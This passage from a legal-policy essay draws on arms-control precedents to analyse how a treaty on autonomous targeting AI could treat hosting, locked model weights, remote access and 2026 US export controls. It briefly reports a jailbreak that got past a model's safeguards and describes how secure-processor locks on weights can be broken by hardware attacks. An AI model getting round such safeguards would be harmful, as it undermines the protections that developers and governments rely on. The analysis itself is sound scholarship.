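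Neither government has published much of a legal defence. Putin said that the Americans had done the same for decades and that Russia would do it "without violating our obligations". That claim is hard to reconcile with Russia's position in 2015.

The United States, Russia and the states that host their nuclear weapons are all parties to the NPT, so nuclear sharing does not show how a treaty deals with outsiders. The treaty forbids the two suppliers to transfer control of the weapons and forbids the hosts to accept it, but what counts as control is disputed. If an American officer gave a host the codes, the host would breach the treaty by accepting them. A host outside the treaty would have no such duty, so only the supplier's obligation would prohibit the transfer.

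The parties nearly commented on these arrangements at their review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that a revised draft in mid-May noted discussion of "longstanding and evolving" sharing arrangements and recommended further dialogue. Several NATO states objected even to this, saying that sharing was older than the treaty and consistent with it. Some wanted the document to credit sharing with discouraging host states from building their own bombs.

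The conference president removed the paragraph at midnight, as the last day began (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). He then decided not to put the draft to the conference, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The conference therefore adopted no position on nuclear sharing, and the next one will not meet until 2031.

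### Treaties that forbid hosting

A treaty can ban stationing explicitly. During the NPT negotiations, the Latin American states proposed a text that would have required parties to prevent the "storage, installation, deployment" of nuclear weapons in their territories by anyone. Article 1(1)(g) of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bars parties from allowing any stationing, installation or deployment of nuclear weapons in their territory or at any place under their jurisdiction or control.

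Under this wording, it doesn't matter who guards the vault or knows the code. A state that joins with another state's weapons on its soil must have them removed, and in 2022 the parties set a limit of 90 days. The duty falls on the host, so it applies even if the weapons' owner rejects the treaty. But a host can avoid the duty by not joining, and all five NATO hosts and Belarus have stayed out. The Netherlands was the only one of them to take part in the negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the text.

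The Convention on Cluster Munitions has no clause on hosting another state's weapons, which has led to a dispute over American stocks in countries that joined, since the United States has not. The convention forbids parties to stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, but neither ban clearly covers these stocks. The duty to destroy stockpiles applies to munitions under a party's "jurisdiction and control", and a host has little control over a depot that American soldiers run. The convention, adopted in 2008, also defines transfer, which the NPT does not. Title and control must pass to someone else, in addition to physical movement. The United States therefore does not transfer cluster munitions to a host when it moves them across the host's territory under American command.

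Opponents of hosting therefore rely on the assistance clause. In a 2011 statement published by Human Rights Watch, the Cluster Munition Coalition argued that a party that lends a non-party land to store cluster munitions is helping it to stockpile them. It treated transit in the same way, since an aircraft could otherwise cross a party's airspace on its way to drop cluster bombs. In 2011, nine states publicly took this position on transit and six took it on foreign stockpiles, after 15 had expressed similar views in earlier years. In 2010, the United States had removed its stocks from Norway, and Britain had announced that no foreign stockpiles remained on its territory. Australia took the opposite view, and its 2012 law lets non-party forces keep cluster munitions at bases there.

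Germany faced this question when the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023. Unlike the United States and Ukraine, Germany has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. German public television reported in 2024 that some of the shells had come from an American depot at Miesau, in south-west Germany. The German government did not stop the deliveries. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention as foreign minister in 2008, said as president in July 2023 that Germany could not obstruct the United States in this situation, though he still thought Germany's opposition to the weapon was right.

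The coalition reads the clause to mean that Germany was in breach once it knew what the convoys carried and let them pass. This is the more natural reading of a clause against assisting anyone, because the depot and the roads contributed directly to deliveries that Germany could not lawfully have made itself. A defender of the government would answer that shipping an ally's own munitions is the kind of military cooperation article 21 permits. That answer depends on the permissive reading of article 21 and stretches it somewhat, since Germany was not fighting alongside anyone in Ukraine.

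Germany's War Weapons Control Act bans carrying nuclear weapons or cluster munitions through German territory. The legislature anticipated the issue for nuclear weapons and expressly exempted those under the control of NATO members, but it made no such exception for cluster munitions. Even so, it's doubtful that a German prosecutor could enforce the ban against American forces moving their own shells.

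### Soviet inspectors on allied bases

A treaty can also depend on the cooperation of a host state that is not bound by it. In the INF Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Only these two states were parties, but American missiles were based in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. Soviet inspectors needed access to those bases, and the United States could not oblige the British government, for example, to let them in by promising access itself.

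The treaty called such states "basing countries", and the two sides obtained their consent separately. On 11 December 1987, three days after the signing, the five NATO hosts reached an agreement with the United States to allow inspections. They also exchanged notes with Moscow. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which hosted Soviet missiles, made matching arrangements for American inspections. The hosts agreed to admit inspectors at short notice and give them diplomatic protections, but took on no duty to disarm. Soviet officers were visiting the British base at Greenham Common by the summer of 1988.

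West Germany also had 72 Pershing 1a missiles, for which the United States kept the nuclear warheads. The treaty did not cover these missiles because they belonged to a state that was not a party to it, which Moscow saw as a serious gap. Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed this obstacle in August 1987 by promising to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs, and the United States agreed to give up the warheads. American custody of the warheads helped the treaty, because the German missiles were of little use without them.

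The method suits AI in one respect. If Pelland put its systems in data centres in Nerland, the other parties to an AI treaty could inspect them only with Nerland's written consent, so the treaty could require Pelland to obtain that consent before installing anything. But the systems would be harder to check by sight than the missiles, several metres long, that the Soviet inspectors came to count, because racks of processors look the same whatever model they run.

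### What a lock on software can reproduce

Encryption can make stored weights useless to anyone without the key, as a code lock does for a bomb. But a processor has to decrypt the weights to run the model. On an ordinary server, a technician in Nerland who controls the machine could then copy them from memory.

Secure processors address this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area that the server's operator can't read. Nvidia has offered this feature on its data-centre processors since the H100. Before Pelland releases a key, the processor sends Pelland a signed report of the software it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. Pelland can refuse the key if Nerland has altered the software, for instance by removing a confirmation screen. Pelland can also make the key expire.

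A remote shut-off usually works by letting a key expire, and Pelland has to choose how long each key lasts. With a 24-hour key, Nerland can keep using the system for up to a day after Pelland decides to cut it off. With a ten-minute key, an enemy can shut down Nerland's targeting in the middle of a battle by jamming the link for fifteen minutes. A nuclear lock avoids this trade-off because the bomb stays locked unless it is to be used, and it needs no connection while locked.

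The bomb has American guards as well as a lock. A server in Nerland is in a building that Nerland controls, and secure processors are much weaker against somebody who can open the case. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which an attacker attaches a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracts the secret keys on which recent Intel and AMD protections depend. They reported that it also undermined Nvidia's attestation. Pelland could post its own guards in the data hall, which would come closest to the arrangement at a NATO air base.

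| | American bomb in an allied vault | Encrypted model on an ally's server |
|---|---|---|
| Normal condition | Locked | Unlocked whenever it is working |
| What one release allows | One bomb, on one mission | Every request until the key expires |
| If the host defeats the lock | It has one bomb | It has a file that it can copy without limit |
| What the owner can check afterwards | How many bombs are left | Whether its own copy still runs, but not whether others exist |

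Nerland may not need to break the lock if it can train a substitute model on the system's answers. A stored bomb doesn't pose the same risk, because storing it doesn't teach the host how to build one.

Hosting a system gives a state some power over it. After the failed coup of July 2016, the Turkish authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base, where the United States keeps bombs, and cut the base's mains power for about a week. The bombs stayed safe in their vaults without mains power, but a data centre would have stopped working once its generators ran out of fuel. Both governments could therefore, in effect, switch off a data centre stationed this way.

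### Nerland's drones on Pelland's base

Suppose Nerland keeps a squadron of drones at an air base in Pelland, and the drones can attack people without human approval. Nerland's crews operate them, and Nerland holds every key.

Pelland has transferred nothing, and it probably breaches no other provision of the example treaty while the drones stay in their hangar, because the treaty does not forbid its parties to possess such weapons. The treaty also has no counterpart to article II of the NPT, so Pelland could accept some of the drones as a gift, provided it never used them.

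Pelland's legal position changes when the drones take off to attack people, because it is then supplying the runway, the electricity and perhaps the fuel for a particular forbidden mission. If it knows what the mission is, it breaches the assistance clause. Nerland's sole custody is no defence, because it shows only that the drones were not handed over, and Pelland has promised not to assist with their use.

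Pelland could make its consent conditional. American bases in Britain have operated since the early 1950s on the understanding that the two governments would decide jointly whether to use them in an emergency. Pelland could likewise insist that no drone leaves the base unless an officer will approve each attack. Pelland would find this hard to check once the drones had crossed the border, because Nerland could then set them by radio to attack without approval.

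Nerland might also plan to hand the drones to Pelland's crews in a war, as NATO plans to do with its bombs. If those crews used the drones, Pelland would breach the treaty's first line. Pelland could not argue that the treaty stops applying in wartime, because a rule about attacking people would then almost never apply.

A hosting ban modelled on article 1(1)(g) would be simpler. Pelland would have to refuse the squadron, whoever controlled the drones and whether or not they ever flew. The drafters would need to define the forbidden system by what it can do, or Nerland could avoid the ban by delivering the drones with the approval step switched on.

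### Pelland's system on Nerland's servers

Now Pelland owns the system and Nerland hosts it. The software recognises people in pictures, selects which ones to attack, and orders Nerland's armed drones to attack them without anyone's approval, so it presumably counts as a complete system under the treaty's second line, on transfer.

While the file is stored encrypted in Nerland as a reserve for a crisis, Pelland can use NATO's argument almost word for word and say that it has moved the system but kept control of it. The argument fails, as it does for the bombs, when the crisis comes and Pelland releases the key to Nerland's commanders, because they then have control. Pelland is also assisting every unapproved attack that follows.

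Most armies would want to use such a system every day, with the key renewed automatically. Suppose Pelland's computer sends a new key every hour after checking that the software is unaltered. Pelland has custody in the technical sense, because the system would stop within an hour if Pelland withheld the key. But no official in Pelland makes any decision about a strike. An automatic message would not count as the British delegate's "explicit and concurrent decision", so under that test Nerland would have control.

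Pelland could meet that test by having one of its own officers decide on each attack, but then, as with the shared targeting software, the treaty wouldn't forbid the system. So an owner that controls each use of this kind of weapon doesn't need the custody argument.

Nerland could still break the lock and copy the file. Pelland would not then have transferred the system, because Nerland would have stolen it, just as the United States would not have transferred a bomb that Turkish soldiers seized at Incirlik. Pelland's case would be weaker if it had put the server in an unguarded room in Nerland, knowing that Nerland's engineers could defeat the lock with a device costing less than $1,000.

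## Using models and computing power without receiving them

Pelland can avoid the problem of locks and guards by keeping its system and offering Nerland only access, which means the use of something that stays with the provider. Nerland might send pictures to Pelland's model or rent processors in Pelland to run its own model, and in both cases it would receive only the results.

A ban on transfer usually does not cover remote access, because the customer receives no weapon, component or blueprint, and no control over one. But while the link works, access can be almost as useful to Nerland as owning a copy.

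BIS, the US Commerce Department's export bureau, issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a company renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It therefore seemed that a Chinese company barred from buying the most advanced American chips could lawfully rent time on the same chips in Malaysia.

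In 2026 the US government departed from this position twice, first for models and then for computing power.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

The first case concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the newest models of the American company Anthropic. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company switched off both models for all customers, Americans included, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its older models remained available.

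The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. This one, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for every foreign person in the world.

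According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. They feared that attackers could use the model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. One allows the government to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows it to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

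Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the letter gave no details, officials had offered only verbal evidence, and the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had a product to defend, and the government published no evidence against which to check its account.

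The department eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic said the organisations it could now serve were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. On 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, the department withdrew the licence requirement.

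Doubts about the order's legality remained after it ended. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new claims in the order. The first is that a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, is a controlled item, and the second is that letting somebody use the model remotely is an export. The second claim contradicts the three advisory opinions, which were still on BIS's website. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. The power concerning foreign military intelligence applies to specified countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the government had used it to restrict people everywhere.

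An American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide, so the claim that access is an export remains untested.

### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice. This is easy to believe, because an online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to screen by citizenship, since one login may serve a whole department or a product that thousands of other people use.

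American export law has long had a rule for laboratories and factories that causes the same difficulty. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An employer can apply this rule because it knows its workers and can check their passports, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to check the passports of people it doesn't know. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users.

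The order also made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the order covered British nationals on the same terms as Russian ones. The restrictions eased two weeks later, first for American organisations, so a Canadian engineer at an American power company could apparently regain access to Mythos 5 before an engineer at a Canadian power company.

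This did allies little harm, because the models were new and the older ones still worked. An army that depended on such a service for targeting would be much worse off. If Pelland's government wrote a similar letter to Sarn, Nerland could suddenly lose its software for reasons unrelated to Nerland.

Under the example treaty, giving Nerland access is safer for Pelland than handing over the weights, because Pelland can cut the access off. For the same reason, Nerland will want the weights or a model of its own. So the more readily a supplier cuts off access, the harder it becomes to persuade allies to accept access instead of a copy.

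### The November 2026 rule on computing power

The second change concerned chips. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and it came into force three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) justifies the rule on the grounds that rented computing power can train and run models that help foreign militaries and intelligence services, for example with weapons development or cyber-espionage. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", as an executive order requires.

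An exporter now needs a licence when four conditions are met:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, that are subject to American export rules.
2. They are going to a data centre outside the United States.
3. The data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" to or for companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.
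4. The exporter knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's maximum speed. It is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group.

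Each H100 counts for 15,832 towards the threshold of 12,000,000, so 758 of them exceed it. For Nvidia's newer chips, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the number at 334 B200s, or 223 B300s, which fit into four racks. The abandoned rule that contained classification 4E091 would have let a customer receive more than twice the new threshold each year without a licence.

TPP describes the hardware, so a chip has the same TPP whether it is training a model, running one or sitting idle.

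### Whose computing power counts

The November rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, whereas the June letter depended on a person's passport. A Chinese citizen who works for a German carmaker fell under the June letter but doesn't affect the carmaker's position under the November rule. The Munich subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese under the November rule even if all its staff are German. The November rule is much easier for a data centre to apply, because companies have registered owners and there are far fewer companies than users.

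Companies could use intermediaries to conceal who the customer is, so the words "to or for" also cover indirect access. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, or supplies it with one, the Chinese company counts as the customer. Dividing the work between buildings may not avoid the rule either, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole.

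Exporters have to check all this through the data centre. BIS expects them to obtain the results of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility gives suppliers an incentive not to ask questions, which this presumption reverses.

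The rule can also apply after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and two years later starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs a licence, although the chips have not moved or changed owner. BIS has in effect brought access under export law by defining "transfer" broadly. A treaty could do the same, but its text would have to say that "transfer" includes access, since nobody would otherwise read the word that way.

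Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". It is unclear who has to apply. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption, because BIS says there that data centres serving recommender systems also need a licence after 90 days.

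### The new licence countries

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian company needs one. Both are still subject to the separate rule on whom they serve.

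Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS's summary and the other law firms' accounts list only the five countries. This may be because the Emirates already belonged to a group of countries for which exporters needed a licence, in which case only the exception is new. The exception would favour named organisations within a country, much as the second Anthropic letter favoured named partners.

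The rule does not seem to have changed in its first weeks. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the rule as BIS issued it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies already have to comply. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group says American policy could turn toward deals with China or strict enforcement of the controls, and expects something in between.

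### What the rule leaves open

The most important omission for military purposes is everything below 12,000,000 TPP. A cluster of 757 H100s falls just under that threshold. If each chip achieved 40% of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, which is typical of well-run training, the cluster would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which classification 4E091 began. So the threshold does limit the training of the largest models.

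But the same cluster could train the seven-billion-weight model from scratch in a little over three weeks. Retraining a published model of that size on a billion tokens of labelled images would take about a day on a single H100. Running the model takes even less computing. By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight for each token, so if a picture is a thousand tokens, one H100 could label nearly 30 pictures a second. An army could run its targeting software on a few rented chips, and no American exporter would have to ask how the chips were being used.

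The data-centre control covers only users in embargoed countries, and the list of those countries has no connection with whether a state has accepted limits on military AI. Katten names 24 countries besides Macau, none of them a NATO member. An ally that has rejected every declaration on military AI may rent as many chips as it likes. Cambodia and Zimbabwe are on the list and would still face the restriction if they joined a treaty limiting military AI.

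The new control also does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported. On the wording of the rule, a Chinese company may therefore rent computing power in Virginia that it could not rent in Malaysia without a licence. The US government does, however, have other powers over companies on its own territory.

With 4E091 gone, the rule doesn't cover weights either. If a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips without breaching the rule, it can download the weights and keep them after the lease ends.

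BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. It calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. That is plausible for conditions on new shipments of chips, because its powers have long covered the end use of exported goods as well as their destination. The case is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips years ago and is only taking on a new customer, since BIS had told the industry that providing computing capacity was not covered. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which still has not become law, and that support suggests it may have doubted that it already had the power.

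BIS also claimed that part of the restriction had applied since 2023. It now interprets a rule from that year, on exports "for an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country, as having covered chips abroad if such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. It invites companies that breached this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable", which seems an understatement.

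The rule's origin was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule, though the rule's origin doesn't make it unlawful.

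### Nerland's model in Pelland's data centre

Suppose Nerland has trained its own targeting model and runs it on processors it rents in a data centre owned by Pelland's government. Nerland's drones send video over a satellite link. The model selects people in the video and directs the drones to attack them, and no officer approves the strikes.

Pelland has transferred nothing to Nerland. The only file that crossed the border went from Nerland to Pelland, and the example treaty doesn't forbid receiving one. The treaty's line on transfers would not apply even if Nerland used all the processors in the building.

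It seems more natural to say that Nerland uses the system and Pelland helps. The selection takes place on Pelland's machines, which might mean that Pelland is using the system too. That argument had some force for the shared headquarters, but here Pelland's technicians only replace failed disks and keep the cooling running, and they don't choose targets or settings.

So the assistance clause determines the result, which depends on what the computing power is for and what Pelland knows. The table keeps the earlier assumption that the clause requires knowledge and a specific connection to a forbidden act.

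| Pelland's processors | What Pelland knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Nerland will use it for unapproved strikes | Breach |
| Train the model | Nerland will only keep the weapons in reserve | No breach |
| Run the model during strikes | Nothing about whether anyone approves them | Probably no breach |
| Run the model during strikes | Nobody approves them | Breach for as long as the service continues |
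| Run the army's payroll | Nobody approves the strikes | No breach |

The example treaty and the American rule therefore have opposite weaknesses. The American rule limits the large clusters needed to train advanced models but doesn't cover the few chips needed to run a small one. The treaty covers those few chips once Pelland knows what they do, but it allows any amount of training for a weapon that Nerland doesn't intend to use.

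Pelland may find it hard to learn what its processors are doing. The secure processors that could protect Pelland's model on Nerland's servers can also protect Nerland's model from Pelland. If Nerland encrypts everything, Pelland's technicians see only how much power the processors use and when data arrives. They may notice that traffic rises whenever Nerland launches an attack, which suggests military use but doesn't show whether an officer approves each strike. Pelland could refuse to rent out processors on those terms, but an ally that keeps its targeting methods secret would probably go elsewhere.

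Once Pelland knows about the forbidden use, it has to stop the service, but it may be unable to stop only that use. Nerland might run its air defence on the same machines, or use the same model for strikes that officers do approve. Anthropic had the same problem in June, when it disconnected everyone because it could not separate the users it had to block from the rest. Pelland would do better to require separate accounts for attack drones from the start, so that it can close those and leave the air defence running.

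If Sarn owns the data centre, Pelland must pass a law to control it, and copying the American rule would be a poor choice. That rule's threshold would miss the targeting model, which needs only a few chips. Its ownership checks would be more useful, especially if Nerland's army rented its processors through a reseller. Pelland's law would have to depend on what the customer runs, regardless of the number of chips, and Sarn would have to find out what the customer is running.

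The treaty itself could forbid parties from running such a system for anyone, or letting anyone run it, on computers under their jurisdiction or control. That would cover Sarn's data centre in Pelland, but it might not cover one that Sarn's subsidiary operates in a third country outside the treaty. The American rule applies in such places because it covers American chips wherever they are. Pelland could copy that part of the rule only if the data centre depended on chips or technology from Pelland.

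## Conditions that follow a system after delivery

American export rules can apply to a data centre in a third country because the chips inside it came with conditions. Suppliers of weapons and nuclear equipment have long attached conditions too, often for customers that had not joined any treaty on the subject. Nobody can make Nerland join the example treaty, but Nerland may still promise something to Pelland in exchange for a model. If they put that promise in a bilateral treaty, it binds Nerland, but only towards Pelland.

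Suppliers usually start with an end-use assurance, a promise about who will use an item and for what. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, Ukraine promised in writing not to fire them into towns and to record where it used them, though neither state had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A supplier can also reserve the right to approve any re-transfer. Switzerland used such a right in 2022, when it refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine. Some agreements also let the supplier's officials inspect the items after delivery, for example by counting missiles in a foreign depot.

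If the recipient breaks the conditions, the supplier's main remedy is to stop supplying. The Reagan administration suspended shipments of cluster munitions to Israel in July 1982, after Israel had used American ones in Lebanon, and the suspension lasted six years.

These tools suit shells and missiles, which don't change after delivery. Reactors are harder to control this way, because the owner can use one to make plutonium, which the supplier never delivered and may fear most. An AI model is more like a reactor in this respect.

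### Safeguards that follow the material

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked that it did. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, which by its own account was consistent with the promise.

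By then the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a much stricter model. Its 1965 document INFCIRC/66 sets out the terms of safeguards agreements, under which a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and admits inspectors. These agreements follow particular items, whereas non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT accept safeguards on all their nuclear material under a different document. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have all accepted INFCIRC/66 agreements for some of their facilities.

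Safeguards under INFCIRC/66 can cover:

1. the material or facility that the supplier delivered;
2. any nuclear material that the recipient uses or processes in a supplied facility, even if the recipient mined it;
3. any plutonium or similar material that the recipient produces with safeguarded material, and whatever it later produces with that.

Canada supplied Pakistan with a power reactor in Karachi under IAEA safeguards, then stopped sending fuel in 1976. By 1980, Pakistan was running the reactor on fuel it had learned to make itself. IAEA inspectors stayed because the reactor had been supplied under safeguards.

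INFCIRC/66 has a rule for mixtures. Suppose a state puts some safeguarded fuel into a reactor it built itself. If that fuel contains 20% of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor, and the reactor makes ten kilograms of plutonium, safeguards apply to two kilograms. At 30% or more, they apply to all ten.

With a few exceptions, the recipient may send safeguarded material abroad only if safeguards will continue there or the material is going back to its supplier. The obligation ends once the material is used up or diluted beyond recovery.

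But INFCIRC/66 does not cover anything outside this chain. A state can run an inspected reactor on imported fuel and build an uninspected one nearby with the engineers it trained on the first.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

India's 1974 nuclear test led the main exporters to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are political commitments, which each government carries out through its own export law. The first set, published in 1978, required safeguards on the items supplied and assurances about re-transfer. In 1992 the group decided to supply reactors and fuel only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear activity. The rule exempted the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT. Other customers could no longer buy for a civil programme while keeping a military one outside safeguards.

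India would not accept this, and the group exempted India on 6 September 2008 at the urging of the United States. In return, India had agreed to separate its civil and military facilities and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards by 2014. It also reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and promised not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.

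Supporters of the exemption argued that refusing to trade nuclear technology with India had failed. India had tested again in 1998 and was never going to join the NPT, since the treaty would have required it to disarm first. It had also been careful about its exports. The deal gave inspectors access to eight reactors that they could not otherwise have entered, and gave a state outside the rules a reason to accept some of those rules.

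Opponents worried most that India, which had little uranium of its own, could import fuel for civil reactors and save its domestic supply for weapons. They also thought it unfair to give India access to this trade while it kept its nuclear weapons, since other states had given up nuclear weapons partly to gain that access. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted trade to end automatically if India tested again, but the exemption contains no such clause. Pakistan soon asked for equal treatment. China agreed to build it two more reactors, saying they were part of an arrangement that predated China's membership of the group.

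The gain in inspections looks smaller because India chose the 14 reactors and had no reason to list any that it wanted for its weapons programme. Still, the opponents never explained how continued refusal would have changed India's behaviour. Their best point was that the group gave up its strongest condition without getting a limit on the production of weapons material.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

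Unlike nuclear suppliers, who at least know which reactor gets the fuel, the suppliers of a modern combat aircraft may not know which air force gets a part.

The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014. It covers eight kinds of conventional weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, and article 4 extends it to parts exported in a form that lets the buyer assemble the weapon. Three articles do most of the work:

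- Article 6 bans a transfer that would violate a UN arms embargo or another of the exporter's treaty obligations. It also bans a transfer if the exporter knows, when it authorises it, that the recipient would use the items for genocide, crimes against humanity or specified war crimes.
- Article 7 applies if article 6 doesn't. The exporter must assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security, and whether somebody could use them for serious violations of the law of armed conflict. It must refuse if it finds an "overriding risk". An exporter that later learns something relevant "is encouraged" to reassess.
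- Article 11 requires parties to take measures against diversion, for example by examining everyone involved in the deal and asking for end-use assurances.

These duties all fall on the exporter, so the recipient need not be a party to the treaty. Britain and the Netherlands are parties, while the United States and Israel signed the treaty but never ratified it.

### How the F-35 pool works

Eight partner nations build and maintain the F-35, a stealth combat aircraft. *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), an English High Court judgment, describes how British companies send components to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to a Global Spares Pool that keeps the existing fleet flying. Britain is the largest supplier after the United States and the only source of many critical parts. Israel is a customer rather than a partner, but it draws spares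 from the same pool.

The Netherlands is nearer the end of the supply chain than Britain. It hosts one of three international hubs that store American-supplied parts for delivery to air forces, according to NJB's *Dutch storage and supply of F-35 fighter jet parts*. Dutch officials can therefore see when a shipment is addressed to Israel, whereas the shipments British officials see are usually addressed to the pool.

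Article 11 doesn't help much with this, because a British part that Israel draws from the pool hasn't been diverted. Every partner knew that Israel was a customer. A more ordinary worry about diversion arose in November 2026, after a news report that China had obtained sensitive F-35 parts. The Dutch government's *Schriftelijke reactie op het nieuwsbericht ‘Problemen voor de F-35’* (2026), a letter to parliament, began by explaining how the shared pool is owned.

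### The Dutch litigation

In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued a permanent general licence for F-35 parts, with Israel among the permitted destinations. The minister reviewed it after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, and left it unchanged. The organisations Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum then sued to stop the exports.

They lost in the lower court but won on appeal. On 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of the law of armed conflict, and ordered the state to stop the exports. The state complied but appealed, arguing among other things that the court had shown too little restraint on national security and foreign policy.

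According to the Dutch government, the Court of Appeal accepted that if Israel went to war with other states in the region, the Netherlands could in principle license parts on condition that Israel did not use its F-35s in Gaza. It is hard to see how anyone would have checked this, since a repaired aircraft can fly to Iran one day and to Gaza the next.

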